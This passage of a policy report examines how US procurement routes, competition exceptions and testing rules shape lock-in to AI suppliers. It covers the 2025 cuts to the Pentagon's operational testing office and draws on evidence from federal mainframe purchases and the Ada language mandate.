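# How government procurement categories lock in particular AI systems and safety standards

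## How governments buy AI and when testing duties begin

Ministries, city councils and armed forces buy artificial intelligence (AI) through public procurement, much as they buy trucks or payroll software, under legal categories that legislatures mostly wrote for other goods. In the United States, an office can take an AI system as a free trial, add it to an existing software contract, or build a defense program around it with dedicated staff and a place in future budgets. The choice affects which companies may compete, which funds the office can use and how early anyone has to test the system.

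The procurement category may also affect how hard the system is to replace. Lock-in means that a buyer can't practically change supplier or standard, even when a better one is available, because leaving costs more than staying. The switching cost is what the buyer would have to spend or lose to leave. It includes moving data, retraining staff, building new integrations, getting new approvals and disrupting work.

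A purchasing category could contribute to lock-in by letting a supplier win a contract without competition, or by letting an office build its daily work around a system before the required tests are due. Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, and the answer depends first on what the rules require.

### Competition and its exceptions

US federal agencies must, by default, open their contracts to competition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026), the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to let every "responsible" supplier bid, meaning any with the money, capacity, record and integrity to do the job. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, sets the procedures for meeting that requirement.

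Congress allows seven exceptions. An agency may limit competition when:

- only one responsible source exists;
- the need is unusually urgent;
- the government wants to keep an industrial or research capability alive, or needs an expert for a legal dispute;
- an international agreement dictates the source;
- another statute authorizes or requires the choice;
- disclosing the need would compromise national security;
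- the head of the agency decides that the public interest calls for it.

A sole-source award is a contract that goes to one supplier without competition. The contracting officer must normally justify it in writing, and companies that lost the chance to bid can protest.

Agencies rely heavily on these exceptions. In fiscal year 2025 they committed about $793 billion to contracts and awarded almost $278 billion of that, or 35 percent, without full and open competition. The share has stayed between 31 and 38 percent since 2015, so AI explains little of it. Agencies use the exceptions partly to save time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the Pentagon took an average of 31 days from solicitation to award on competitive contracts overall, but 322 days on high-value ones.

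The exception for a single responsible source is the most relevant to lock-in because it allows for the advantage that an incumbent builds up. When an agency orders more of a highly specialized product or service, the statute lets it treat the original supplier as the only possible one if switching would duplicate costs that competition would not recover, or would cause unacceptable delay. This is close to a test of whether switching costs are high. The Army Corps of Engineers used the exception for HURREVAC, a program that helps emergency managers plan hurricane evacuations, because it said no other vendor had the technical and operational knowledge to run it. The urgency exception can also protect an incumbent, but more briefly. When a replacement contract runs late, the agency may keep the existing supplier on a "bridge contract", normally for no more than a year.

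The full-competition rule does not cover some purchases, so they need no exception. The Congressional Research Service lists small purchases under simplified procedures, changes within the scope of an existing contract, orders on existing contracts, and other transaction agreements, which are not legally procurement contracts. Most of these have lighter competition procedures. Still, several offices can end up using an AI product without anyone holding a full competition for it or formally explaining why not.

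### One product, seven routes

Suppose a company has built a program that ranks incoming intelligence reports so that a military analyst sees the most urgent first. The program could reach that analyst by any of seven routes without a change to its code.

The usual names for these routes mix types of agreement with ways of managing a purchase. Pilots, orders, FAR contracts and other transaction agreements are ways of making a deal with a company. The middle tier, the software acquisition pathway and the program of record describe how the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) manages and funds what it is buying, and each still needs a contract or agreement. Routes can also be combined, since a middle-tier effort can run on an other transaction agreement and a program of record can use the software pathway.

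In a **free pilot**, the company lets twenty analysts use the program for three months without charge. Because the office spends nothing, it can invite any company it likes. Federal law restricts voluntary services to the government, so the office's lawyers will normally want the company to sign a promise not to ask for payment later. The program needs security approval if it connects to a government network, but nobody has to show that its rankings are good. Civilian agencies have separate AI rules, with exemptions for pilots.

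If the analysts like the program, the quickest way to buy it is to order it on an existing contract. Agencies sign broad contracts that many offices can order from. Some cover a group of suppliers, some cover a reseller that can add the company's program to its catalogue, and some, called enterprise agreements, cover a single supplier's products. Only the contract's holders can compete for the order, so there is no competition when there is only one holder. The ordering office usually pays from its operating budget.

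A new contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is open to all responsible suppliers unless the agency invokes one of seven exceptions. The agency pays with money that Congress has appropriated for the purpose. Before accepting the product, the agency inspects it against the terms of the contract, so the rigor of the inspection depends on the requirements the buyer included.

**Prototype agreement.** An other transaction agreement (OTA) covers research, prototypes or follow-on production and is generally outside the FAR. The Pentagon must use competition as far as practicable, a looser duty than full and open competition. Congress wanted OTAs to attract companies that do not usually work for the military, so an agreement normally needs such a company in a significant role, or partners who bear part of the cost. The money usually comes from research and development funds. The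 parties decide what the prototype must do to count as a success. If it succeeds, its maker may receive a production award without a new competition, provided it meets conditions in the statute.

Congress created the **middle tier of acquisition** in 2015 for systems that the Pentagon can prototype or field within about five years. This route skips many steps of a major program. The ranking program would now have a program office, a budget and a test strategy, but the military service would approve that strategy itself unless the Pentagon's independent testing office had chosen to oversee the program.

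The **software acquisition pathway** is for software delivered in frequent releases, the first within a year of initial funding and later ones at least annually. Users are supposed to try each release and report back. Congress specified that software on this pathway does not count as a major defense program unless a senior acquisition official directs otherwise, which affects testing.

A **program of record** has an approved place in the multi-year budget and an office responsible for it. This is more a status than a method of purchase, and the ranking program could reach it through any of the other routes. By then, thousands of analysts may have been using the program for years.

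| Route | Who may compete | Where the money comes from | Compulsory, besides security authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free pilot | Whomever the office invites | The supplier | Usually nothing |
| Order on an existing contract | Holders of that contract | Usually the ordering office's operating budget | Whatever the contract or order specifies |
| FAR contract | All responsible suppliers, unless an exception applies | Funds appropriated to the buying agency | Inspection against the contract's terms |
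| Prototype OTA | Companies that answer the announcement; competition as far as practicable | Mostly research and development funds | The tests written into the agreement |
| Middle tier | Depends on the contract or OTA underneath | The effort's research or procurement budget | The service's test strategy; independent oversight only for listed efforts |
| Software pathway | Depends on the contract or OTA underneath | The program's own budget | Testing as releases appear; independent oversight only for listed programs |
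| Program of record | Depends on the contract or OTA underneath | An approved line in the multi-year budget | For major programs, developmental tests, then operational tests before full production; for smaller ones, the service's own rules |

### Three kinds of assurance

Officials and suppliers often describe a system as "approved" or "tested" without saying for what. These words can mean at least three different things.

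Before a system runs on a government network, an official must sign an authorization to operate, which accepts the system's security risk. For the ranking program, reviewers would ask who can log in, where the reports are stored and whether an intruder could alter them. The official then decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The authorization does not show that the program puts the right reports at the top.

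Developmental testing compares a system with its specification. If the contract calls for the program to catch 95 percent of the urgent reports in a test set, testers run the program on the set and count how many it catches. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, notes in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the manufacturer itself may do this work, sometimes on a version that differs from the final product.

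Operational testing checks whether a system works in the hands of the people who will use it. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) quotes the legal definition, a field test "under realistic operational conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat use "by typical military users". The board, which advises the secretary of defense, says developmental testing checks that a system meets its design requirements, while operational testing checks that it achieves its purpose. Testers would give the ranking program to ordinary analysts on a slow network at the end of a long shift, perhaps with an adversary planting false reports, and see whether the unit acted on the right information sooner. According to POGO, the law bars manufacturers from taking part in these tests so that they cannot influence the result.

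Most of the systems that the Pentagon's independent testers assessed in fiscal year 2025 fell short in some way, even though the Pentagon had considered them ready for operational testing. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the testers were able to judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found 4 effective, compared with 89 of 167 (53 percent) over the previous nine years. They found 3 of 13 systems suitable, a measure that includes reliability, safety and training, compared with 48 percent earlier. Survivability improved, with 6 of 12 systems passing compared with 30 percent earlier, and the failures came mainly from vulnerability to cyberattack. The annual numbers are small, and few of the systems are AI products.

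### The law behind operational testing

The independent testers work for the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983, after a 91–5 Senate vote. It was responding especially to scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in the hands of troops in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. The director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress, so a military service that wants a new weapon cannot simply suppress an unfavorable assessment.

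The core duty covers major defense acquisition programs, which POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* describes as programs above certain cost thresholds, plus any that the director or the secretary designates as major. The office approves the operational testing plans for these programs, watches the tests and evaluates the results. The Pentagon may not decide to build more than a first batch until the office has reported to Congress. POGO puts that batch at 10 percent of the total purchase in many cases. In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing, which checks how well weapons destroy their targets and how well crews and vehicles survive being hit.

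The Pentagon can go ahead with production after a bad test report, as it did with the F-35 fighter despite serious deficiencies on record. It can also legally field a system before testing ends. Seven of the 28 system evaluations that DOT&E published in fiscal 2025 were "early fielding" reports, and the office says it often had too little data for a full judgment in early fielding and early testing.

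A limit on production also suits software less well than aircraft. The first ten aircraft are expensive, and the next three hundred cost far more. Copies of a program cost almost nothing, and a software team may release a new version every few weeks, so it is much less clear where the small first batch ends or which version the verdict applies to.

Beyond the compulsory programs, the director may add others to an oversight list. DOT&E gives three criteria for the list: the program's cost, strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, and a role in providing a critical military capability. The September 30, 2025 list includes software, such as the military's health records system and the Navy's personnel and pay system, and autonomous systems, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Our imaginary ranking program could therefore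 come under independent oversight whichever Pentagon route it took, but this would be mandatory only if it became a major program.

### The 2025 cuts and the shorter list

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop every function the law did not require. He cut the office from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Staffing later rose to 45. The office lost two directorates, including the one that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. New units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the others. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which draws on GAO's audit, is the fullest press account of these changes.

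GAO's audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), describes how the changes affected daily work. Action officers, the staff who assess individual programs, told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract ended. They thought the changes made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

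The oversight list shrank as well, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to the table in GAO's report. That is a drop of about a third, after several years in which the list had between 237 and 266 programs.

Other published figures do not match these. In an October 2025 letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross told Hegseth that his department had reported 251 programs to Congress on August 5, and that two days later the testing office had posted a list that omitted 94 of them, which leaves 157. Later in the letter, however, they ask about 99 lost programs. POGO also counts 99 lost, from 251 to 152.

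The totals differ mostly because the parties counted different sets of programs on different dates. POGO's 152 covers only the programs marked for operational testing on the summer list, dated July 31. According to DOT&E's annual report, the 173 covers systems under operational or live-fire oversight, or both, on September 30. The office kept some programs under oversight for live-fire testing alone, so they count toward the 173 but not the 152. POGO gives the Army's new XM7 rifle as an example, and the rifle's weapon family appears among the 173. The same distinction might explain the gap between 94 and 99, although the letter does not say so.

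The count also depends on the date, because the list changes during the year. The two lawmakers named the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft among the programs cut from operational testing that summer, yet the aircraft is on the September list. Either the office restored it or it had stayed under live-fire oversight. Counting every row of the Pentagon's published list can give another number, because the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Oversight List* also marks programs for developmental oversight, which is a different office's job. GAO's table shows that 173 programs remained after the cut, but Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 173 as the number before 90 programs were removed.

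So the drop from 265 to 173 seems the best single measure, because both figures come from one series, but it probably overstates the loss of scrutiny. Defense News reports that the auditors found several reasons for removal: some programs had completed testing, the Pentagon had canceled some or merged them with others, and the office judged that some no longer needed oversight. A merger can shorten the list even if testers still monitor the same equipment. The totals do not separate out the programs removed because the office judged oversight unnecessary, which are the removals that deserve attention.

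### Speed, savings and the middle tier

In a memo quoted by Breaking Defense, Hegseth justified the reorganization by saying that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" slowed the delivery of good systems to troops, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth put in charge of the office, also cited redundancy in his August 2025 reply to Warren, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). That November Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, an imperfect weapon that arrives in time may save more lives than a perfect one that arrives late.

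This argument has some merit, and people outside the administration had made parts of it earlier. In 2024 the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to move from testing tied to acquisition milestones to continuous testing, which would suit AI software much better than a single large trial. But the board also said this shift would require, among other things, a trained testing workforce. The reorganization removed most of the office's staff before the new approach was in place.

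The savings are hard to assess. In an August 2026 letter, Warren and her colleagues wrote that as of May the Pentagon had offered no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Defense News reports that the Pentagon had also missed a deadline for telling Congress how the cuts had affected testing. Warren and Norcross had earlier pointed to press reports that the cuts were retaliation for the office's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project. Golden Dome is still on the September 2025 list, which weakens the simplest version of the retaliation claim. However, the lawmakers noted that several space programs that might become part of Golden Dome were removed from the list in the summer.

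The argument applies most directly to AI in the middle tier, because a fast route for prototypes suits a new technology. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to extend its oversight of middle-tier efforts. As of February 2026, 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, or about one in seven, were on the oversight list. Coverage was thin at that date, but a single count cannot show how much of the thinness dates from 2025.

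Congress excluded middle-tier efforts from the definition of a major defense acquisition program, whatever they cost. The automatic testing duty therefore never applies to them, and DOT&E has to choose which ones to take on. With a third of its former staff, it will choose fewer. GAO reported that action officers worried the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO made no formal recommendation, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should require DOT&E to oversee these efforts in some form.

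How seriously to take the warning is a matter of judgment, because the action officers were describing a possibility and had an obvious interest in the size of their own office. Defense News points out that the audit identified a risk but no confirmed case of a system reaching troops with a problem that testers had missed. The lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring than it looks, because finding them was the job of the people who left. Even a program manager acting in good faith, if under orders to deliver quickly, has an incentive to choose the route that usually has no outside examiner.

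The services' own testing could in principle fill the gap, but a separate audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), gives limited grounds for confidence that it will. It compares Pentagon test policies with leading practices such as involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds and collecting user feedback. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the audit found some of these practices in the policies for the software and urgent-need pathways, but largely not in those for major programs and the middle tier. The imaginary ranking program might therefore be tested better under the software pathway than under the middle tier, though neither guarantees an independent verdict. These findings concern written policy, and a good program office can do more than policy requires.

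In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Those duties still do not include the middle tier by name.

Meanwhile, it has become harder for outsiders to follow what the office covers. POGO found that on July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon called a proactive step to strengthen operational security. The reports were still online in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses, and POGO has posted copies. Only holders of a government access card can open the current edition of DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026), dated July 2. To find out whether a particular AI system is under independent operational oversight, a member of the public can consult the September 2025 list, which may be out of date, or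 ask the Pentagon.

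## Federal mainframe computers: measuring the incumbent's advantage

Governments have made few large AI purchases so far, and most are too recent to show how hard it is to switch suppliers. There is better evidence from mainframes, the large central computers that hundreds of federal offices used in the 1970s to keep records, process checks and run calculations. Economists later used official inventories of each office's computers to measure the advantage a supplier had when an office already used its machines.

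Changing supplier was expensive mainly because of software. A program written for one manufacturer's machine often needed rewriting before it would run on another's, and GAO (1980) found that in most systems the programs cost considerably more than the equipment. An office that switched might also have to retrain its staff, run the old and new computers side by side for a while, and alter the building to hold both. Three years earlier, GAO's *Millions In Savings Possible In Converting Programs From One Computer To Another* had estimated that converting programs cost the federal government more than $450 million a year. Not all of that came from changing supplier, since an office might also have to convert its programs when it moved to an incompatible newer machine from the same manufacturer.

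For the 1980 report, the auditors examined six competitive purchases in which agencies had to convert their programs. Every agency had underestimated the cost and time. When the auditors put realistic conversion costs into the comparison, the existing supplier would have won two of the six contracts that it had lost. In one case the new supplier was still cheaper. In the other three the existing supplier could not have won anyway, because it had not bid, had stopped making computers or had been disqualified. The auditors thought better estimates could have saved about $5.1 million across the six purchases. They blamed the poor estimates partly on inexperience. An office might convert its programs only once in eight years, and by then the people who had done it before could be gone.

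### How competition turns into dependence

An office can hold a fair competition with many bidders and still have only one realistic supplier a few years later. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), explains this through "asset specificity". An asset is specific to a relationship if it loses value when used elsewhere. Programs that run on only one make of computer are an example, and so is an operator's knowledge of that computer. Once buyer and supplier have made such investments, the competition among many bidders becomes a relationship between very few, both during the contract and at renewal.

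Some of this specificity is visible at the start, but some develops only as people learn on the job. A contracting officer who counts the bidders at award therefore cannot tell how many serious bidders there will be at renewal. Williamson noted several ways to respond. The parties can sign a longer contract with credible commitments on both sides, or the buyer can bring the work in-house or ask for a less specialized product, which usually performs somewhat worse.

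Suppliers anticipate the buyer's dependence, and this affects their initial prices. In their survey of the theory, *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) set out a simple model with two periods and two identical suppliers. Suppose that serving the buyer costs either supplier 100 in each period and switching suppliers between periods costs the buyer 25.

In the second period, the rival will offer its product at 100, but switching would cost the buyer another 25. The existing supplier can therefore charge just under 125 and keep the business, for a profit of 25. Both suppliers know this in advance, so in the first period each is willing to lose up to 25 to win the customer, and competition pushes the opening price down to 75. The buyer pays 75 and then 125, or 200 in all, which is what the two periods cost to supply.

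So a low initial price followed by a high one does not necessarily harm the buyer overall, and the low price may not be an attempt to drive out competitors. One-dollar offers of AI services to US agencies look like the first half of this pattern, but they do not prove that prices will rise later.

However, the result depends on the strong assumptions that suppliers compete away all of their future profit at the start and that the buyer wants the same quantity whatever the price. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, wrote that in most theoretical models switching costs raise suppliers' profits and lower social welfare, because each supplier concentrates on its own captive customers instead of competing hard for everyone else's. Pricing can also distort what people buy. If a printer sells below cost and its ink is expensive, customers may choose too fancy a printer and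 then print too little. Klemperer conceded that there was little convincing empirical evidence on profits, although limited laboratory evidence pointed to higher profits.

In the model, the same buyer receives the discount and later pays the higher price, but in a government agency, one office may get the discount this year while another office, or a later Congress, pays for the renewal. The total could still be 200, but the people who made the first decision would have had no reason to add it up.

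Staying with a supplier is sometimes the right choice. If a rival's computer is worth 10 more to an office but switching costs 25, the office should stay, even if it would have chosen the rival when starting afresh. Under Williamson's remediableness test, an existing arrangement counts as inefficient only if someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place at a net gain, after subtracting the cost of switching.

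### What the purchase records show

In *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (1990), the economist Shane Greenstein tested whether federal agencies favored the supplier they already had. A supplier's installed base is its equipment already in use. Greenstein compared each office's inventory from one year to the next, treated new systems as purchases, and counted 2,282 mainframe systems acquired between 1972 and 1983. He left out machines designed specially for the government so that he could compare federal offices with private companies doing similar work.

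Offices that had used a single supplier often made their next purchase from the same one. Honeywell kept 84 percent of these purchases, Sperry-Univac 73 percent, Burroughs 60 percent, IBM 56 percent and Control Data 46 percent. IBM's rate was surprisingly low, because in surveys of private companies about 90 percent of its customers stayed, compared with 60 to 80 percent for other suppliers.

Raw rates can mislead, because offices differed in what they needed. A scientific office with large machines might have bought from Control Data twice simply because Control Data made good large machines. Greenstein therefore used a multinomial logit model, a standard statistical method for choices among several options. It gives each supplier a score for each purchase, and the probability that the office chooses supplier *j* is

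P(*j*) = exp(score of *j*) / sum of exp(score) over all suppliers.

The score depends partly on the office's history with the supplier: whether it already had one of the supplier's systems, how much it had invested, and how old its newest machine was. It also depends on features of the office and its order, such as the size of the system and whether the buyer was the Navy or a civilian agency. Greenstein estimated the model on 559 to 613 purchases from the five largest suppliers, depending on how he classified machines from two companies that had left the business. He included offices with no previous system, where switching costs should be low, and excluded those with systems from more than one supplier.

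In the basic version of the model, having a system already in the office raised a supplier's score by about 1.73, which multiplies its odds of winning by about 5.6. If five suppliers would otherwise each have a 20 percent chance, this advantage raises one supplier's chance to nearly 60 percent.

How much an office had invested in a supplier's systems mattered much less than whether it had any of them. Greenstein suggested that this would make sense if most switching costs were one-time costs of getting started, such as setting up an operating system and training staff. If so, much of an office's dependence on a supplier begins with the first system, well before the supplier has a large share of the office's budget.

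### Why IBM did worse

One explanation for IBM's low rate was political. The Brooks Act of 1965 gave the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, authority over large computer purchases. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, who wrote the act, wanted more competition, and many people in the field believed that his committee delayed orders for IBM machines. If so, oversight could have offset some of IBM's advantage as the incumbent.

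Greenstein found that incompatibility between IBM's own computers explained most of the gap. Many federal offices still had IBM's 1400 series from the early 1960s. IBM's popular later families, the 360 and 370, were compatible with each other but not with the 1400. IBM supplied software that let a 360 imitate a 1400, but government auditors advised against relying on it because it used the new hardware inefficiently. An office with a 1400 therefore faced a difficult conversion even if it stayed with IBM.

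The pattern changed when Greenstein added a variable for offices that already had an IBM 360 or 370. Those offices chose IBM again about as often as other suppliers' customers chose the same supplier again. Offices that had only other IBM machines were about as likely to choose IBM as offices that had never bought from it. The model also accounted for the age of the newest machine on site, so old computers alone do not explain the difference.

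This is the study's best evidence that switching costs mattered, because both groups had the same supplier but differed in whether the office could carry its programs over to the next machine. The comparison also suggests that an incumbent can lose its advantage through its own product decisions. The published version (Greenstein 1993, *RAND Journal of Economics*) presents the result as possibly the first econometric measurement of how incompatibility affects competition.

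### What the study could not separate

Switching costs may explain why an office keeps buying from the same supplier. But the same record of purchases could arise because the supplier has the better product for that office, the staff simply like it, or the supplier has learned enough about the customer to write a better proposal. Greenstein included what he could observe about each office, but he could not observe its tastes or how satisfied it was. He acknowledged that "the degree of lock-in can never truly be identified".

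Oversight made switching costs harder to infer from purchases. GSA's procedures may have given little weight to high conversion costs, in which case a weak link between past and future purchases would not show that switching was cheap. Comparing IBM's product families narrows the possible explanations but doesn't settle the matter, because offices that had bought a 360 or 370 may also have had the kind of work that IBM's later machines did best.

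The same difficulty affects any argument about a current AI supplier. Palantir's repeated orders from the Pentagon, for example, could reflect either dependence or users who like the product. It would be more useful to find a break like the one between the 1400 and the 360, where the supplier stayed the same but the cost of moving the work changed.

Greenstein's later work was also cautious about how common lock-in was. *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors* (Greenstein, 1995), a history based on the government's own studies of conversion, concluded that late-1970s mainframes had many of the features people associate with lock-in. It found that lock-in had decided the outcome in several well-documented cases, but that it was unclear whether this was true across a wide set of purchases. The six purchases GAO examined fit this description, since realistic conversion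 costs would have changed two of the awards and left at least three as they were.

Stronger counter-evidence comes from the period when organizations began to replace mainframes with networks of smaller computers. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) used data on more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States to study when they switched. They tested several popular explanations for the timing, including supplier lock-in, which they rejected. Their own explanation centered on "co-invention", the work that users must do to make a new technology useful in their organization. Replacing mainframes was a different decision from choosing between two mainframe suppliers, so the two findings can both be right. But an office that is slow to leave an old system may be held back by the difficulty of reorganizing its work, whoever supplied the system.

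### How buyers saw the costs

Buyers' dependence on a supplier was partly their own choice. *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors* (Greenstein, 1997) examined how computer users dealt with incompatibility. It found that switching costs came mainly from operating systems and application software, the programs that do an office's particular jobs. Users who looked ahead knew that everyday decisions about programming and maintenance would affect the cost of switching later.

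The choice of programming language could affect how easily an office changed computers. An office could write its payroll program in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions and typically runs on only one make of computer, or in COBOL, a language designed for business programs and not tied to a particular machine. Either program could calculate the payroll correctly, so the difference might not matter until the office wanted a new computer. GAO advised agencies that better software at the outset would reduce conversion costs later, although complex systems would remain expensive to move.

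Greenstein also described buyers who prepared for incompatibility, or coped with it, by changing their investments, gathering information, altering their management practices and manipulating bidding procedures. Manipulation of bidding procedures makes it harder to determine what effect a purchasing route has, because an office that already depends on a supplier may choose the procedure that lets it keep that supplier.

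Greenstein (1995), in *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding*, examined why agencies bought some mainframes from a single source and held competitions for others. The reasons included the degree of competition among suppliers, the value of the purchase, and the agency's long experience with its incumbent. Someone who simply compared sole-source and competitive purchases could therefore mistake dependence that existed before the purchase for a result of it.

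### When it pays to ignore the cost of switching

If switching costs are real, it seems obvious that a buyer should add them to a rival's bid. GAO took this view in 1980, having reported that February that no written policy dealt adequately with the question. By the end of the 1970s, agencies were complaining that GSA gave conversion costs too little weight and forced them into unnecessary switches. GSA then settled on a policy of estimating these costs systematically and adding them to incompatible bids.

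Cabral and Greenstein (1990), in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems*, argued that the case for this change was incomplete. The auditors had shown that switching costs were large and could alter who won, but they had assumed that suppliers would bid the same amounts under either rule. An incumbent that knows the buyer will add 25 to every rival's bid can raise its own bid by almost 25.

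Suppose the two suppliers' products are equally good, each supplier knows the other's costs, and each bids just low enough to win. Supplying the system costs the rival 90, and switching costs the buyer 25. If the buyer counts the switching cost, the rival's bid comes to at least 115, so an incumbent with lower costs can win by bidding just under 115. If the buyer ignores the switching cost, the incumbent has to bid just under 90 to be sure of winning.

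| Incumbent's cost | Buyer's total if it counts the switching cost | Buyer's total if it ignores it | Effect of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | Just under 115, paid to the incumbent | Just under 90, paid to the incumbent | Saves 25 |
| 100 | Just under 115, paid to the incumbent | About 125: 100 to the rival and 25 for switching | Costs 10 |
| 120 | About 120: 95 to the rival and 25 for switching | About 145: 120 to the rival and 25 for switching | Costs 25 |

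If the incumbent's cost is 85, the buyer saves 25 without switching, because the threat of switching is enough to bring the price down. The saving comes out of the incumbent's profit.

When the incumbent's cost is 100, the rival wins by bidding just under 100, and the buyer then pays another 25 to switch, for a total of 125 instead of 115. Agencies complained about this kind of "unnecessary switch." Ignoring the switching cost also raises the buyer's total when the rival would win under either rule, as in the last row, because the rival no longer has to cut its price to offset that cost.

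A central purchasing agency has to set one rule for many offices, so the best rule depends on whether the incumbents are the cheaper suppliers. Cabral and Greenstein showed that the agency does better to ignore switching costs when few offices are tied to the more expensive supplier, and to count them when many are. They pointed out that the officials who debated the policy never discussed whether the main incumbents, IBM and Univac, had lower costs than their challengers.

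The government can also count only part of the switching costs. In one of their examples, a system is worth 2 to an office, and the two suppliers' costs are 1 and 1.1. Half of the offices are tied to each supplier, and switching costs range evenly from 0 to 1. By their formulas, the government's average net benefit per office is 0.65 if it ignores switching costs, about 0.45 if it counts them in full, and at most about 0.79, which it gets by counting 21.5 percent of them. Counting a small part prevents the most expensive switches while keeping incumbents under pressure. The exact percentage depends on the numbers in the example, most of which a real agency would have to guess.

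This works only if the buyer can commit to the rule before it sees the bids. Suppose the incumbent in the earlier example, whose cost is 85, ignores the rule and bids 110 against the rival's 90. The office would rather keep the incumbent, since switching would bring the total to 115. If the incumbent expects the office to give in, it has no reason to bid under 90. The buyer has to be willing to switch even when that costs more than staying, or at least convince suppliers that it would.

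An office that has to live with the disruption can't easily make that threat believable. Cabral and Greenstein argued that the government could do so in the 1970s because GSA, rather than the office that would use the computer, chose the winner, and administrative law governed how it chose. Some offices would complain about this arrangement even if it saved the government money overall, because they paid for conversions while the savings from lower bids appeared elsewhere. Offices could also try to get around it by writing technical requirements that only their existing supplier could meet.

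Such a commitment is harder to make today when the exception for a single responsible source applies, because high switching costs can themselves justify skipping competition. The exception can spare an agency a wasteful conversion, but it also gives the incumbent reason to expect that high switching costs may protect it from rival bids.

Counting switching costs can give agencies a reason to exaggerate or increase them. GSA could not easily detect exaggeration, and Cabral and Greenstein asked what would stop an office from "loading up" on switching costs to favor the supplier it liked. An office that wrote its programs for one machine would have a stronger case for buying that machine again.

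## Standards imposed through purchasing: Ada, GOSIP, FedRAMP and model-neutrality terms

A central authority can require a common standard in every purchase to try to keep offices from depending on one computer supplier, but the offices can then become dependent on the standard instead. More recently, the US government has used purchasing rules for other aims, including the security of cloud services and the political neutrality of AI models.

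A purchasing standard does little unless suppliers offer good products that meet it and someone is willing to refuse the ones that don't. The Pentagon had trouble with both when it tried to standardize on the programming language Ada.

### Ada

In the 1970s, the Pentagon's software used at least 450 programming languages and dialects, by a widely cited estimate. Some were specific to a single project or contractor, and often only the original developer could maintain a system. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council review that the Pentagon requested, describes this as vendor lock-in and traces the Pentagon's response.

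The Pentagon commissioned a new language, Ada, mainly for software built into equipment such as aircraft and missiles. It released Ada in 1980, and in 1983 Under Secretary Richard DeLauer required it for new mission-critical software. Projects could still get permission to use certain older languages, and many did, so in 1987 the Pentagon extended the requirement to most of the software it bought or wrote. To use another language, a project now had to get a waiver and show that the alternative would cost less over the system's life. Commercial off-the-shelf products needed neither Ada nor a waiver.

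Waiver requests went to very senior officials, separately from the other reviews of a program. The National Research Council committee learned that the services had granted only 31 waivers since 1992, with 3 in the Army and 14 each in the Navy and the Air Force. Yet the Pentagon's code suggests that many programs weren't using Ada. In 1994 Ada made up 33 percent of the mission-critical code written in general-purpose languages of its generation. Another 22 percent was in C, which had never been on the Pentagon's list of approved languages. Some of that code was older than the rule or exempt from it. Even so, the committee thought that weapon systems alone should have produced many more waivers.

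The officials approved most of the waiver requests they received, but managers were afraid to ask because they thought a request would reflect badly on them. Some ignored or manipulated the process, while others used Ada where another language would have been cheaper. Programs often passed up good tools for building graphical interfaces because the tools did not produce Ada or were not written in it. The committee also doubted that the officials would have had the expertise to judge every case if all the projects that needed waivers had applied.

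Ada never became popular outside the Pentagon. The first usable compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, arrived years late and were slow, unreliable and expensive. C compilers were much easier to build. By one estimate from the mid-1990s, fewer than 5 percent of professional programmers in the United States worked in Ada. Engineers also had reason to avoid Ada because it might limit their careers. In the job advertisements the committee reviewed in two newspapers, fewer than 3 percent of the references to programming languages and tools were to Ada, compared with more than 23 percent each for C and C++.

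The Pentagon had also lost much of its influence over the software industry because the commercial market had grown so quickly. By the 1990s, companies sold good products for logistics, finance and office work, but few of those products were written in Ada. In those fields, the Ada requirement mostly kept the Pentagon from using widely available commercial software.

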